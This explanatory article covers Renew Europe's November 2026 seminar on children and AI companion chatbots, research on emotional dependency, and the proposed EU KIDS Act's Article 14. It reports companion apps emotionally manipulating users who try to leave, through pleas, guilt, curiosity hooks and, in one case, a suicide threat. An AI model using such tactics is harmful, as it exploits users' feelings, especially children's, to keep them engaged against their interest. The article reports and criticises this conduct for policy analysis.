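# Renew Europe on who is responsible when AI chatbots harm children (November 2026)

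## What Renew Europe said on 10 November 2026

Renew Europe is the liberal, pro-European group in the European Parliament, the European Union's directly elected chamber. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) sit in groups of like-minded national parties, and Renew Europe includes Renaissance, the party of the French president Emmanuel Macron. On 10 November 2026 the group held a seminar in the Parliament on children who turn to AI chatbots for companionship and published a statement, *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026). The statement has no legal force, but it matters because the Parliament is considering a draft law on the same subject.

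The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts EU laws. The Parliament then negotiates the final text with the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, and a draft becomes law only if both accept the same wording. The Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act on 17 September 2026, and it is not yet law. The act would put obligations on social media, video-sharing platforms, online games and AI chatbots (Galissaire, 2026, *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*). A rule in Article 14 would require chatbot providers to avoid features that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (proposal quoted in Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*).

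Before that proposal, the EU had no legal framework specifically for AI companions, which are chatbots built for personal, emotionally engaging conversation, such as Character.AI and Replika. Negreiro and Anaç (2026) noted this in May for the Parliament's research service, but said companions might still come under the AI Act (the EU's general law on artificial intelligence), the Digital Services Act (its law on online platforms, or DSA) or the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

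### The seminar and its speakers

The keynote speaker was Megan Garcia, a US lawyer and campaigner for child safety. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024, aged 14, after conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, and Garcia sued the company. The US Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-256* lists her as a witness on 16 September 2025, and CADE's *Parents tell congress AI chatbots put children at risk* reports that she told the senators, "The goal was never safety." Renew Europe writes that Garcia has testified about why she believes the chatbots contributed to her son's death, but does not itself claim that they did.

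Veronika Cifrová Ostrihoňová, a Slovak MEP from the party Progresívne Slovensko, argued that in a long conversation, a child can know that they are talking to a chatbot and still feel that they owe it time or affection. She gave the example of a child who tries to leave and gets the reply "I'll be lonely without you". For that reason, she wants companies to run tests that cover weeks of chatting, because by then a child may have come to trust the chatbot.

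Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP, was more concerned with the company behind the chatbot. He said parents may be able to read the chat but will find it much harder to learn how the company planned for the chatbot to respond to a lonely or upset child. He wants the people who make those choices to be able to explain how they tested for such risks and what they did about them.

Even the easier half of McNamara's contrast may overstate what parents know, because some seem unaware that their children talk to chatbots at all. In June 2026 the polling firm YouGov surveyed 970 French children and teenagers aged 11 to 17, and 1,138 parents of children in that age range. Galissaire reports that 40% of the 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, while the parents' estimates came to 26%.

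The Commission, AI experts and researchers from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin also took part in the roundtable. Renew Europe does not report what the Commission's representatives or the experts said. It gives the title of the Trinity research as *An Analysis of AI Companions: Friendship without Boundaries*. According to Trinity College Dublin's *Researchers at Trinity's AI Accountability Lab secure major UK grant*, that is the name of a project funded by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The findings appeared under other titles, in a paper by Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), and in the AI Accountability Lab's July policy brief, *AI Companions* (2026). In the brief, the lab also mentions discussions with McNamara about a possible workshop in the Parliament, and the November seminar seems to be the result.

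From a list of more than 130 apps, Rauh and colleagues chose the five with the most users among those that explicitly sell simulated relationships: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. One researcher followed a fixed script in each app, from opening an account to cancelling a paid subscription. The team then marked every "dark pattern" in the recordings, their term for interface design that steers a user's choices or information to the designer's benefit and at the user's expense, whether or not the designer intended it. The AI Accountability Lab counted 276 of these across the five apps, along with 171 cases in which an app gave its character human traits such as emotions, memories or a life of its own. When the user wanted to leave, characters often responded with hurt or confusion and asked for a justification, which is very close to the reply in Cifrová Ostrihoňová's example.

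The study supports her example better than it supports her point about time. The researchers sent each character a small number of messages, and the longest absence they tried was 25 hours. They played the user themselves, so no child took part, and Character.AI, the service in Garcia's case, was not among the five apps. This method could not show what a companion does in its sixth week with a 13-year-old. The lab does address longer use in its argument about Article 50 of the AI Act, which requires providers to tell users that they are dealing with an AI system. It expects a single fixed notice to do little over weeks or months, because users stop noticing it. Cifrová Ostrihoňová's claim goes further, since it also covers a child who notices the label every day, believes it, and still does not want to hurt the chatbot's feelings.

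### Three meanings of "responsible"

Both MEPs place responsibility on companies, and nobody in the statement puts the burden on parents, schools or children. It is less clear what that responsibility consists of, because the word covers three separate things in the statement.

Suppose a company's chatbot pleads with children whenever they try to log off. The company may have a *regulatory duty* to build the chatbot so that it does not plead. This duty applies before any child is harmed, and a public authority can enforce it without waiting for a victim. The company may also have to *explain itself* by saying what it tested, what it found and what it changed. A truthful explanation can be damning, for example if the company admits that it saw the pleading and kept it because sessions got longer. And the company may owe *civil liability*, an obligation to compensate a particular family after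 the harm, which the family enforces in court.

These come apart in practice. An authority can fine a company whose chatbot has hurt no one, and the fine goes to no family. A company can publish all its test results and owe nobody a cent. Here is how the passages of Renew Europe's statement fall:

| Passage in the statement | What kind of passage it is | Meaning of "responsible" |
|---|---|---|
| Providers would have to ensure that children do not meet features that mimic personal relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependency | Description of the Commission's proposal | Regulatory duty |
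| Companies need to test how chatbots behave after weeks of conversation | Cifrová Ostrihoňová's own demand | Regulatory duty, if the law were to require the tests |
| The people who make design choices should be able to explain how they tested for risks and what they did about them | McNamara's own demand | Having to explain |
| How easily families can seek redress is one question for the Commission's assessment | Open question | Civil liability |

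The wording gets weaker down the table, from what providers "would have to" do, to what companies "need to" do, to what people "should be able to" do, and finally to a question. The question is not attributed to anyone. The sentence before it says that the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025 and said it would assess whether a new proposal was warranted. The directive was meant to make it easier to claim damages over AI. Neither MEP's quotation mentions compensation.

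Renew Europe does not say that families find redress too hard to get today, and it does not ask the Commission for a new directive. On the text alone, a member who wanted a new liability law and a member who thought the existing rules sufficient could both sign the statement. A sympathetic reader could still take the question as a hint that the group wants new rules, because it raised redress in a statement with "who is responsible?" in its title, on a day when a bereaved mother gave the keynote.

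McNamara does not say to whom the company should explain itself, which matters a good deal for the other two meanings. If it is a regulator, his demand mostly strengthens the regulatory duty, since an authority can judge a design better when it has seen the tests. If it is the family, or a court in which the family is suing, the explanation becomes evidence and would help with compensation too. Parents who have only a record of the chat can show what the chatbot said, but to show that the company knew it clung to distressed children and released it anyway, they would need the kind of information McNamara describes. His phrase "the people who make those choices" could also mean either the company as a whole or the individual managers and engineers in it.

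Cifrová Ostrihoňová does not say how many weeks the tests she demands should last, who should check the results, or what a company must do if its chatbot fails. She also does not say whether she reads the proposed KIDS Act as already requiring such tests or wants the Parliament to add them.

The statement does not propose a liability rule or an amendment to the KIDS Act, and it does not call for a ban. It also does not mention Macron, who had called the day before for bans on AI uses that put children at risk. According to the headline, the seminar "exposes gaps in EU laws", but the only possible gap mentioned in the text is the withdrawn directive, and the group only asks a question about it.

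Not too much should be read into this omission, because a press statement about a seminar is an unlikely place for legal drafting, and leaving a rule out is different from opposing it. Still, the statement includes neither of two more definite proposals made earlier that year. In January, *Why Europe Needs Conversational Liability for AI Harms*, by the Green MEP Sergey Lagodinsky and his adviser Francesco Vogelezang (2026), argued that no one is legally responsible when an AI that talks produces harm, and that Europe should close this gap in liability. The premise is sweeping, and whether it holds depends on what existing liability law already covers. In July, the AI Accountability Lab, whose researchers attended the seminar, asked for companion apps to count as "high-risk" under the AI Act, so that impact assessments, human oversight and incident reporting would apply to them.

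### From addictive feeds to chatbots

The group worked on social media before it turned to chatbots. On 15 October 2025 Cifrová Ostrihoňová hosted an earlier seminar in the Parliament, where the group launched a position paper on children's mental health. Neither Renew Europe (2025) nor the group's own summary, *Growing up in the algorithm* (2025), mentions chatbots. The first describes a "silent public health crisis" in which opaque algorithms manipulate children's attention and emotions. The summary is about screens and feeds, and links compulsive social media use to anxiety, depression and weakened self-control.

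The paper set out its measures in 15 points, according to Agence Europe's *Renew Europe group in European Parliament calls on European Commission*. Digital Watch's *Renew Europe urges European Commission to curb addictive design* lists several specific ones: limits on night-time notifications, autoplay switched off for minors, the removal of image filters that carry body-image risks, and age checks that preserve privacy. The group also wanted stronger powers for the national authorities that enforce the DSA. All of these measures concern regulatory duties. Their common aim is to make companies change the product's default settings, so that children don't have to resist it and parents don't have to reconfigure it.

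The group began to speak publicly about chatbots six weeks later, when the Parliament adopted a report on protecting children online on 26 November 2025. In the report, the rapporteur, the MEP in charge of the text, had called for mandatory safety by design and a ban on the most harmful engagement mechanisms for minors, according to the European Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*. Safety by design is a duty to build a service to prevent foreseeable harm, instead of reacting afterwards. In Renew Europe's response to the vote, Petre (2025), *European Parliament pushes back against Big Tech as it adopts child-safety blueprint*, Cifrová Ostrihoňová spoke of "AI assistants nudging vulnerable teenagers towards suicide instead of helping them".

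Renew Europe reports that she also raised Sewell Setzer's case in the Parliament that month and has since pressed the Commission on whether chatbot safeguards work across languages. The question matters because the EU has 24 official languages. A safeguard that detects a suicidal message in English may miss the same message in Slovak, and a company that tests only in English would not discover this. Renew Europe does not mention any answer from the Commission.

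In January 2026 she responded to people's use of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images. In a statement published by Renew Europe (2026), she said that AI-generated child pornography and "nudifiers" (tools that digitally undress a person in a photograph) should be banned in Europe. She added that the Commission could already open formal proceedings under the DSA and suspend Grok temporarily during the investigation. Two weeks later, *EU lawmakers raise pressure to crack down on AI-fueled online harm* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that MEPs were also pressing the Commission over companion chatbots and questioning its weak enforcement of the AI Act, the GDPR and the DSA.

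Renew Europe supports some bans. In March, Renew Europe (2026) recalled that its 2025 policy paper on artificial intelligence had asked for a clear prohibition of AI systems that undress people or produce sexualised content without consent. In that case, the group treated the use itself as harmful. On companion chatbots, it has talked about features, tests and explanations, which leaves room for children to use well-built ones.

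The closest precedent for the November demands is another report, on social media and young people, which the Parliament adopted on 18 September 2026, one day after the Commission proposed the KIDS Act. *Parliament backs stronger protection and a better online environment for young people* (2026) sets out what the group won in that report. Hristo Petrov, the Bulgarian MEP who negotiated it for the group, said that it "puts responsibility back on the platforms", because they design the apps and profit from them. MEPs also asked for dedicated reviews, before release, of how AI products affect children and young people. Cifrová Ostrihoňová's November demand goes further, since a review before release would miss a problem that builds up over weeks unless the company deliberately simulated those weeks.

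In the September report, MEPs also asked the Commission to consider personal liability for serious and persistent breaches of the DSA's provisions on minors. This would make breaches riskier for the individuals responsible, but liability would depend on a breach of the DSA, and the group's account describes no right to compensation for an injured child's family. The report only makes recommendations, which the Commission does not have to follow.

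Age limits are the only part of the earlier position missing from the November statement on chatbots. Petre recorded that Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French MEP from Renaissance, wanted a harmonised "digital age of majority" across the EU when the Parliament voted in 2025.

### The two MEPs' roles

McNamara has the more formal position on AI. He is an independent who sits with Renew Europe, and a former Labour member of the Irish parliament. In the European Parliament, he co-chairs the working group on implementing and enforcing the AI Act and belongs to the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs, according to IAPP's *Michael McNamara*. In January 2026, he and the Swedish conservative Arba Kokalari became the lead MEPs on the "AI omnibus", a package of amendments to the AI Act, as Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026) reported. Lead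 MEPs, or rapporteurs, draft the Parliament's position on a bill and help negotiate the final text.

That file's main purpose was to simplify the AI Act, and the Parliament's version postponed some of the Act's rules. In *Ireland's digital moment*, McNamara (2026) traces the proposal to a practical crisis over technical standards. But MEPs also used the file to add a ban on nudification apps, which McNamara welcomed in the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* as something citizens expect. He later wrote in the Irish magazine *eolas* that the Parliament and the Council were entering negotiations with the same commitment to the ban, and that only the precise wording was left to settle. So he has recent experience of getting a new AI rule into a bill the Commission had written for another purpose.

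Cifrová Ostrihoňová, a former talk show host who has experienced online harassment, has worked more through seminars, speeches and questions to the Commission. Written questions oblige the Commission to state a position on record, but they do not change the law. Parltrack's *8 Written questions of Veronika CIFROVÁ OSTRIHOŇOVÁ* shows that she has submitted them since her first months in office. In October 2024 she asked about the planned EU Centre on Child Sexual Abuse. In November 2024 she asked how Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices, applies to remote biometric identification, and later that month she asked about a change to the algorithm of the social network X before the US election.

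In its statement, Renew Europe gives neither of them a formal role on the KIDS Act. Whoever negotiates the Act for the group will have to decide whether to propose amendments requiring tests over weeks of conversation and an explanation of those tests.

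## When a child becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot

A child is emotionally dependent on a chatbot when they rely on it for emotional support and find that support hard to give up, perhaps to the point where the chatbot replaces other people. Nobody has defined exactly when dependency begins, and several ordinary things look like it from the outside.

A 14-year-old who spends two hours every evening doing homework with ChatGPT is a frequent user. If her school blocked the site, she would be annoyed and open a textbook. A boy in her class who tells a chatbot about a row with his father and feels better is using it for comfort. If he comes back most evenings, gives the character a name and would be sad to lose it, he has become attached to it, as children do to pets and to people in books. He is dependent once he tries to stop and can't, or can't calm down without the chatbot, or no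 longer tells his friends things because he has already told it.

A child may become emotionally dependent on a chatbot while knowing all along that it isn't a person. Mistaking it for a person is a different problem, and telling the child the truth may be enough to solve it.

Dependent users behave in many of the same ways as users who are only attached. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) examined people who had come to harm in relationships with AI companions. These users often treated the chatbot as a genuine companion, told it private, vulnerable things and trusted it, and these behaviours tended to occur alongside dependence and negative emotions. But a child who is merely fond of a chatbot also confides in it and trusts it. A checklist of such behaviours would include many children who could easily stop, so the test for dependence has to include how hard it is for the child to stop.

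### How dependency could build up

Roeingh describes how a friendship with a chatbot could become dependency without a single alarming message. The chatbot remembers that the child was lonely yesterday. It tells the child that it missed them and will always be there, and when they feel misunderstood, it encourages them to come back and talk. After two months of these kind messages, the child may turn to the app first whenever something goes wrong.

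Chatbots are attractive partly because they are always available, even when friends are asleep, busy or in a bad mood, and will stay on the same subject for as long as the user wants. All five companion apps that Rauh and colleagues examined at Trinity College Dublin also nudged users to return regularly, for example with notifications or with messages expressing worry after an absence. Three of them gave users virtual money for their first visit of the day.

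Chatbots also tend to agree with people. Roeingh points out that steady empathy and agreement can make a bot feel like a friend even if it never calls itself one, and that the way developers train language models can produce this behaviour. A 13-year-old who complains about a friend will probably get sympathy from the chatbot. The friend, who has her own version of the story, can seem more difficult by comparison.

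The characters also simulate feelings. Of the 171 human-like traits that the Trinity team recorded, 61 were inner states such as emotions or hunger, and 46 were physical activities, such as going out for coffee with the user. Characters claimed a bond with the user very soon after the first exchange. Replika keeps a "diary" of what the character supposedly did and thought while the user was away. Paradot had 58 such traits and Linky had 18, so a company can sell a companion with far fewer of them.

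Memory makes the relationship feel continuous. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) mentions an app, Nika AI, whose companions write a journal entry about a conversation, including their "feelings" about it, once it passes fifty exchanges. Memory can also protect a child. If a girl mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday, a chatbot that keeps no memory of them may miss what her message on Tuesday means. The proposed KIDS Act therefore restricts memory by default but makes an exception for safety.

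In three of the Trinity apps (Linky, Paradot and Replika), users gain levels with a character and unlock features such as more "intimacy", so a child who leaves also gives up their progress.

This causal account is plausible, but most of its steps are untested. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) maps possible causal paths from the design of companions to harm, and describes them as speculative. The Trinity study established that the features existed in November 2025, but did not measure their effects on users. Many of the 276 dark patterns it counted are familiar sales tricks rather than emotional manipulation, such as a large "subscribe" button next to a tiny "X", and Rauh and colleagues found that money was the main theme.

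When Trinity College Dublin announced the project, it listed three questions, including how chatbot conversations foster emotional dependency. The published study mostly answers a different one, about deceptive interfaces.

To study long-term use, Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chats. The companions asked users to look after them, presented themselves as always there for the user, and coaxed users to keep talking. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up.

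These accounts show that such behaviour happens in real relationships, but not how often. The researchers recruited on social platforms and approached people who had already posted about their experiences, which probably favours dramatic stories. The participants were also young adults in romantic relationships, and a 12-year-old who wants a friend might have a different experience.

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

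Researchers have used controlled experiments to test the appeal to stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked how six popular apps respond when a user wants to leave. OpenAI's model GPT-4o played the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, it sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" after four exchanges, and two of the researchers classified the app's reply.

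PolyBuzz answered 59% of the goodbyes with emotional manipulation, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.AI 26.5% and Chai 13.5%, an average of 37% across the five. The sixth app, Flourish, used none in its 200 replies. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a declared social purpose. Its result suggests that a chatbot can be warm without manipulating people who want to leave.

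In Cifrová Ostrihoňová's example, "I'll be lonely without you", the chatbot implies that it will be hurt if the user leaves. Replies of this type made up about a fifth of the manipulative ones and followed roughly 8% of all goodbyes on the five apps. More often, the chatbot told the user they were leaving too soon.

The Trinity researchers also told each character that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character replied, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". Replika's asked what was making the user want to cancel. HiWaifu's left with a slightly reproachful message, and Paradot's sent only a picture of a blank face. These are single replies, one per app, so they don't show how often each app responds this way.

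To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with one of six replies, chosen at random. Participants could then leave at once or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Polite answers, among people who wrote again |
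|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral: wishes the user a calm day | 16 seconds | 0.23 | not coded |
| Too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 55% |
| Pleading: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 54% |
| Pressing for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 39% |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in words | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 44% |
| Curiosity: one more thing to tell you | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 22% |

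People stayed longer after each of the five manipulative replies than after the neutral one. The replies were assigned at random, so they caused the difference. People stayed because they were curious or, after the more forceful replies, because they were angry and wanted to answer back, not because they were enjoying themselves.

Pleading was among the weakest tactics, and it also put people off. In a further experiment, 1,137 adults read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The neutral reply scored 46 out of 100, the plea 70 and the curiosity hook 43. A company that wants people to stay therefore does better with the hook, which drew far more messages without making people more likely to say they would quit. Someone who checks a chatbot only for declarations of loneliness would miss the hook.

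These experiments don't show dependency. The participants were 42 years old on average and had met Jessie only 15 minutes earlier, and the extra time was less than two minutes. A plea that an adult stranger finds creepy could affect a child who has talked to the same character every night since September very differently, and the experiments don't rule that out.

### Knowing it is a chatbot and feeling obliged anyway

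Cifrová Ostrihoňová claims that a child can know this and still feel they owe the chatbot time or affection, and people do often have social feelings that don't match their beliefs. In the 1990s, plenty of children knew that a Tamagotchi, an electronic pet on a key ring, was a piece of plastic and still worried about feeding it.

De Freitas and colleagues found something similar in adults. They told participants that Jessie was an AI, then read 250 conversations in which people wrote again after a manipulative reply, and counted 43% as polite. One person answered Jessie's repeated pleas with "You have been more than enough". Three quarters of the people in these conversations also repeated that they were leaving, so many were trying to end the chat without being rude to a program.

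Being polite to a chatbot does not mean feeling indebted to it, though. The researchers also asked people whether they felt guilty about leaving or wanted to apologise to the chatbot, and guilt did not explain why anyone stayed. They had partly expected this, because guilt usually needs an established relationship. In another experiment, with 1,160 adults, the goodbye tactic worked equally well after a 5-minute chat and a 15-minute one, but the researchers tested only the curiosity hook. The part of her claim about weeks of growing trust is still a reasonable guess.

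What the child knows about AI also matters. In 2025 Andrew McStay and Vian Bakir surveyed 1,009 UK teenagers aged 13 to 18 who had used AI companions. *Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) reports that 77% knew that AI cannot feel, but 56% believed that AI companions can genuinely think.

A child in that quarter already believes the label "you are talking to an AI", so it doesn't help. The child also believes that an AI can be lonely, so leaving still seems unkind. A notice that the program has no feelings would address that mistake. McStay writes that New York already requires recurring reminders of this kind. He also chaired the group behind a new technical standard on simulated empathy from the engineering body IEEE, which recommends explaining at the start that the program has no feelings and repeating this during long sessions.

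Even the better notice does little for the child Cifrová Ostrihoňová has in mind, because that child already accepts that the chatbot feels nothing and hesitates anyway. A chatbot that doesn't plead would help this child, so Cifrová Ostrihoňová's argument leads to rules about design as well as disclosure.

### What teenagers report

Surveys are better at showing how many children could become dependent on a chatbot than how many are. McStay and Bakir screened 1,279 UK teenagers to find 1,009 who had used a companion, or about 79%, but they defined "companion" broadly. Users named ChatGPT most often, at 78%, and the main reason they gave for use was getting advice. Romance and sex came last, at around 5%.

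Common Sense Media's *What Kids and Families Think About AI Across the EU* (2026) gives a much lower figure, with 5% of teenagers in the EU using AI for companionship and 18% for personal advice. The two results are compatible because a teenager who asks ChatGPT how to apologise to a friend can count as a companion user in the first survey and as an advice seeker in the second. The first survey therefore doesn't show that four in five British teenagers have an AI friend.

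Two thirds of the UK users said that AI had no effect on their friendships. Just over half had confided something serious or important to an AI at least once. The group closest to emotional dependency is the 7%, or about 70 of the 1,009, whom McStay describes as withdrawing into these relationships. That share is small, but McStay says it would be a very large number of teenagers across a whole country. The figures depend on what teenagers noticed and were willing to tell, and a teenager who has drifted away from friends may not connect this with using AI.

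According to Galissaire, 16% of the 11- and 12-year-olds in YouGov's French survey for the think tank interface said they regularly used AI companions, although most of these services set a minimum age of 13. Among children of that age who used any kind of generative AI, 14% said they confided in it.

YouGov also asked young people whether they spent more time on AI tools than they would like, which is the survey's closest measure of difficulty stopping. Of those who used AI companions, 59% said they did, compared with 57% for AI built into social media and 45% for general-purpose AI. Across all the tools, 92% of users said this about at least one. That figure is not very informative, since someone who uses four tools has four chances to regret one of them, and many people would say the same about television. The gap between companions and general-purpose AI is more interesting. Galissaire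 warns against reading any of these figures as evidence of addiction.

The French parents underestimated how often young children use general-purpose AI, but Common Sense Media found that EU parents overestimate how much teenagers use AI for emotional purposes. They guessed that 20% of teenagers use it for companionship and 33% for personal advice, well above what the teenagers reported. A worried parent may therefore imagine a chatbot romance and overlook their child's ordinary daily chats with AI.

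### Cause, correlation and comfort

In the French survey, 50% of regular companion users reported negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all the teenagers surveyed. The 38% includes the regular companion users, so the gap between them and the other teenagers must be a little wider than 12 points.

This could mean that companions make teenagers unhappy. It could equally mean that unhappy teenagers look for someone to talk to at night, as Galissaire points out, or that something else, such as bullying, leads to both. YouGov surveyed these young people only once, in the last week of June 2026, about their mood that week, so the answers cannot show whether the unhappiness or the chatbot use came first. If unhappy teenagers are turning to chatbots for comfort, taking the chatbot away would remove that comfort without addressing the unhappiness.

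Following people over time gives somewhat better evidence. *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, from the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology, describes two years of research led by Aalto University. The research found that emotional reliance could deepen in stages like those of a close human relationship, and that seeking support from a companion could draw users away from important people in their lives. The institute says that long-term use "may" harm wellbeing, and it is right to be cautious, since people who are already losing touch with friends are also the most likely to keep using a companion for two years.

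Randomised trials deal with this problem by assigning chatbots at random. Chen and Hiniker cite one in which investing in a relationship with an AI companion took time and energy away from other people, though only for some groups. Rauh and colleagues cite work by Kirk and others in which users felt more distress at separation when the AI was "relationship-seeking", meaning it tried to build a bond. These two results are the best reason to think that design itself can cause part of what the surveys pick up, and the surveys of children provide no comparable evidence.

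De Freitas and colleagues, who do not defend the industry, also cite their own earlier experimental research, in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness, largely because users felt heard. The 314 participants talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. That is a short time, but much longer than the single chat behind the findings on goodbyes, and anyone who relies on either set of findings should take the other seriously too.

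Young people themselves are mostly positive about AI. In the French survey, 89% of the teenagers familiar with generative AI named at least one benefit, mostly practical ones such as finding information and doing schoolwork. On emotional support, the Autonomy Institute's *Me Myself and AI* (2025) notes that AI companions are cheap, always available and non-judgemental, and can comfort people who would otherwise have nobody.

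The same features seem to produce both the benefit and the risk. AIBM (2025), a US institute that studies boys and men, argues that responsiveness, lasting memory and invitations to intimacy make companion chatbots feel supportive but can also crowd out real relationships. It sees the risk as concentrated in heavy users, who are often already isolated. So the child who gains most from a patient listener may also be the most likely to come to depend on it, and an average over all teenagers will hide both effects.

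### Three hard cases

A 15-year-old has moved to a new town and knows nobody. She talks to a companion chatbot every evening for a month and feels less alone. Roeingh would call this the expected use of such a product, and it doesn't meet the definition of dependency, however many hours she spends on it. A better test is whether she goes when someone at school invites her out. If she does, and the evening chats get shorter, the chatbot has helped her through a bad month. If she stays in because the chatbot is easier, it has begun to replace people, even though she may feel just as comforted as before. A parent or researcher could not tell which was happening from her mood alone.

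Now suppose that the chatbot tells her it will be lonely if she goes. This doesn't make her dependent, and she may roll her eyes, as many adults in the experiments did. But the plea is part of how the product behaves, and it makes her justify wanting to leave, whether or not she is vulnerable. Fiction is different, because a child who is writing a ghost story with a chatbot may want the ghost to beg her to stay, and the ghost is speaking inside a story she asked for. When she says she has to go to bed, the plea adds nothing to the comfort she came for, and Flourish's 200 goodbyes suggest that a company can leave it out. The case against it is therefore fairly strong even without proof that it causes dependency.

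The last case is a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old who use the same app with the same settings. The younger child is plausibly at greater risk. Rauh and colleagues argue that children and teenagers are especially open to influence because their idea of relationships is still forming, and a 10-year-old has had less time to form one. A 10-year-old may also take "I'll miss you" more literally. Neither survey can confirm that the younger child is at greater risk, because the French one began at age 11 and the UK one at 13.

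The 17-year-old faces risks of his own, because he probably has more privacy and more unsupervised hours at night, and he may want a girlfriend as well as a friend. Chen and Hiniker's participants were older than 17 when their companion chatbots sent them messages begging for love. Signs of dependency in a teenager might include cancelled plans and failed attempts to cut down. A 10-year-old has few plans to cancel, because her parents largely decide whom she sees and when the tablet goes off. A tantrum when it goes off proves little, since she might do the same over a cartoon.

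## What the proposed EU KIDS Act would require of chatbot makers

The EU KIDS Act would be a regulation, so it would apply in every member state without further national legislation. Its full title is "EU Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy", and its number is COM(2026) 681. The summary in the European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* is mostly about social media accounts for children under 15, as is most of the public argument. The chatbot rules are mainly in Article 14.

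Chatbot safety has traditionally been about what a chatbot says, for example whether it gives a child instructions for self-harm. Article 14 also covers how the chatbot behaves towards the child over time. Roeingh thinks this may be the most important idea in the proposal.

### What EU law already covered

Article 5 of the AI Act already prohibits certain manipulative or exploitative practices, including exploiting a person's age, but only where the practice distorts someone's behaviour and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A chatbot that tells a 13-year-old it will be lonely without her may well be exploiting her age. It is much harder to show that this message was likely to do her significant harm, particularly if the harm comes from two hundred such messages. Roeingh notes that the AI Act was not written with people's relationships with chatbots in mind.

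Bennett School (2025), the public policy school at the University of Cambridge, found a narrower gap. The AI Act's rules on emotion recognition cover only systems that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so they don't cover a companion chatbot that works out from what a girl types that she is miserable. The bans also focus on workplaces and schools, and she is probably using the chatbot at home. The Act does require the company to tell her that she is talking to an AI.

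The DSA has stronger rules on children, but they do not fit chatbots well. Article 28 requires online platforms that minors can use to ensure "a high level of privacy, safety, and security" for them. According to Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, the Commission has published more than 60 pages of guidelines on what this means and has used the DSA against addictive design. It preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the law with features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications.

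An "online platform" in the DSA, though, is a service that stores what users post and spreads it to the public. A private chat with a bot doesn't obviously qualify. Figueiredo and Brandstätter (September 2025) wrote in *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes* that standalone chatbots are in a "regulatory grey zone". The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH, 2026), a campaign group, asked the EU to make clear that the DSA applies to all chatbots and to give them their own category when it reviews the law in 2027. Until then, it wants the EU to treat the largest chatbots as search engines.

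The Commission has since done the last of these for one chatbot. On 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a category for services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had reported 159 million for ChatGPT, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. From about January 2027, according to Forkast, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce "systemic" risks to minors, meaning risks across the whole service. A companion app with two million users falls below the threshold and does not have this duty, even if its conversations are intimate.

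| Service | Existing EU duties | What the KIDS Act would add |
|---|---|---|
| Companion app with 2 million EU users | Tell users it is an AI; avoid the manipulation that the AI Act bans; unclear position under the DSA | Article 14's duties on design, memory and risk |
| ChatGPT | The same AI Act duties, plus DSA duties to assess and reduce systemic risks | The same Article 14 duties |
| My AI, the chatbot inside Snapchat | The same AI Act duties, plus Snapchat's own DSA duties as a very large platform | The same Article 14 duties, plus limits on how Snapchat presents the chatbot to minors |

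### Which chatbots and which users

Article 14 covers AI companions, such as Replika, and general conversational chatbots, such as ChatGPT. Roeingh writes that the boundary between them is hard to predict, but it has little legal importance because both have the same duties.

Covering both AI companions and general assistants is sensible, since British teenagers named ChatGPT most often when researchers asked about their AI companions. If the duties applied only to companions, OpenAI could argue that it sells an assistant, and a boy who confides in ChatGPT every night would have less protection than one who confides in Replika. *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act*, published on 7 December 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, welcomes the decision to put both in one framework.

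The outer boundary of the rules matters more. A train company's customer service bot is presumably neither a companion nor a general chatbot. A "study buddy" that has a name and a face and expresses affection for the child is harder to classify, and a company might describe it as a tool for learning French to avoid the rules. The Future of Life Institute wants the protections to be "clearly defined", and its five recommendations deal with Article 14 and the provisions that determine its scope.

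If a chatbot falls in either category and minors can use it, the company must treat every user as a minor unless age assurance has established that the user is over 18. Galissaire explains that this default applies to all the proposal's safety-by-design duties. A company therefore can't defend itself by saying it didn't know the user was 14 or by pointing to terms and conditions that exclude children.

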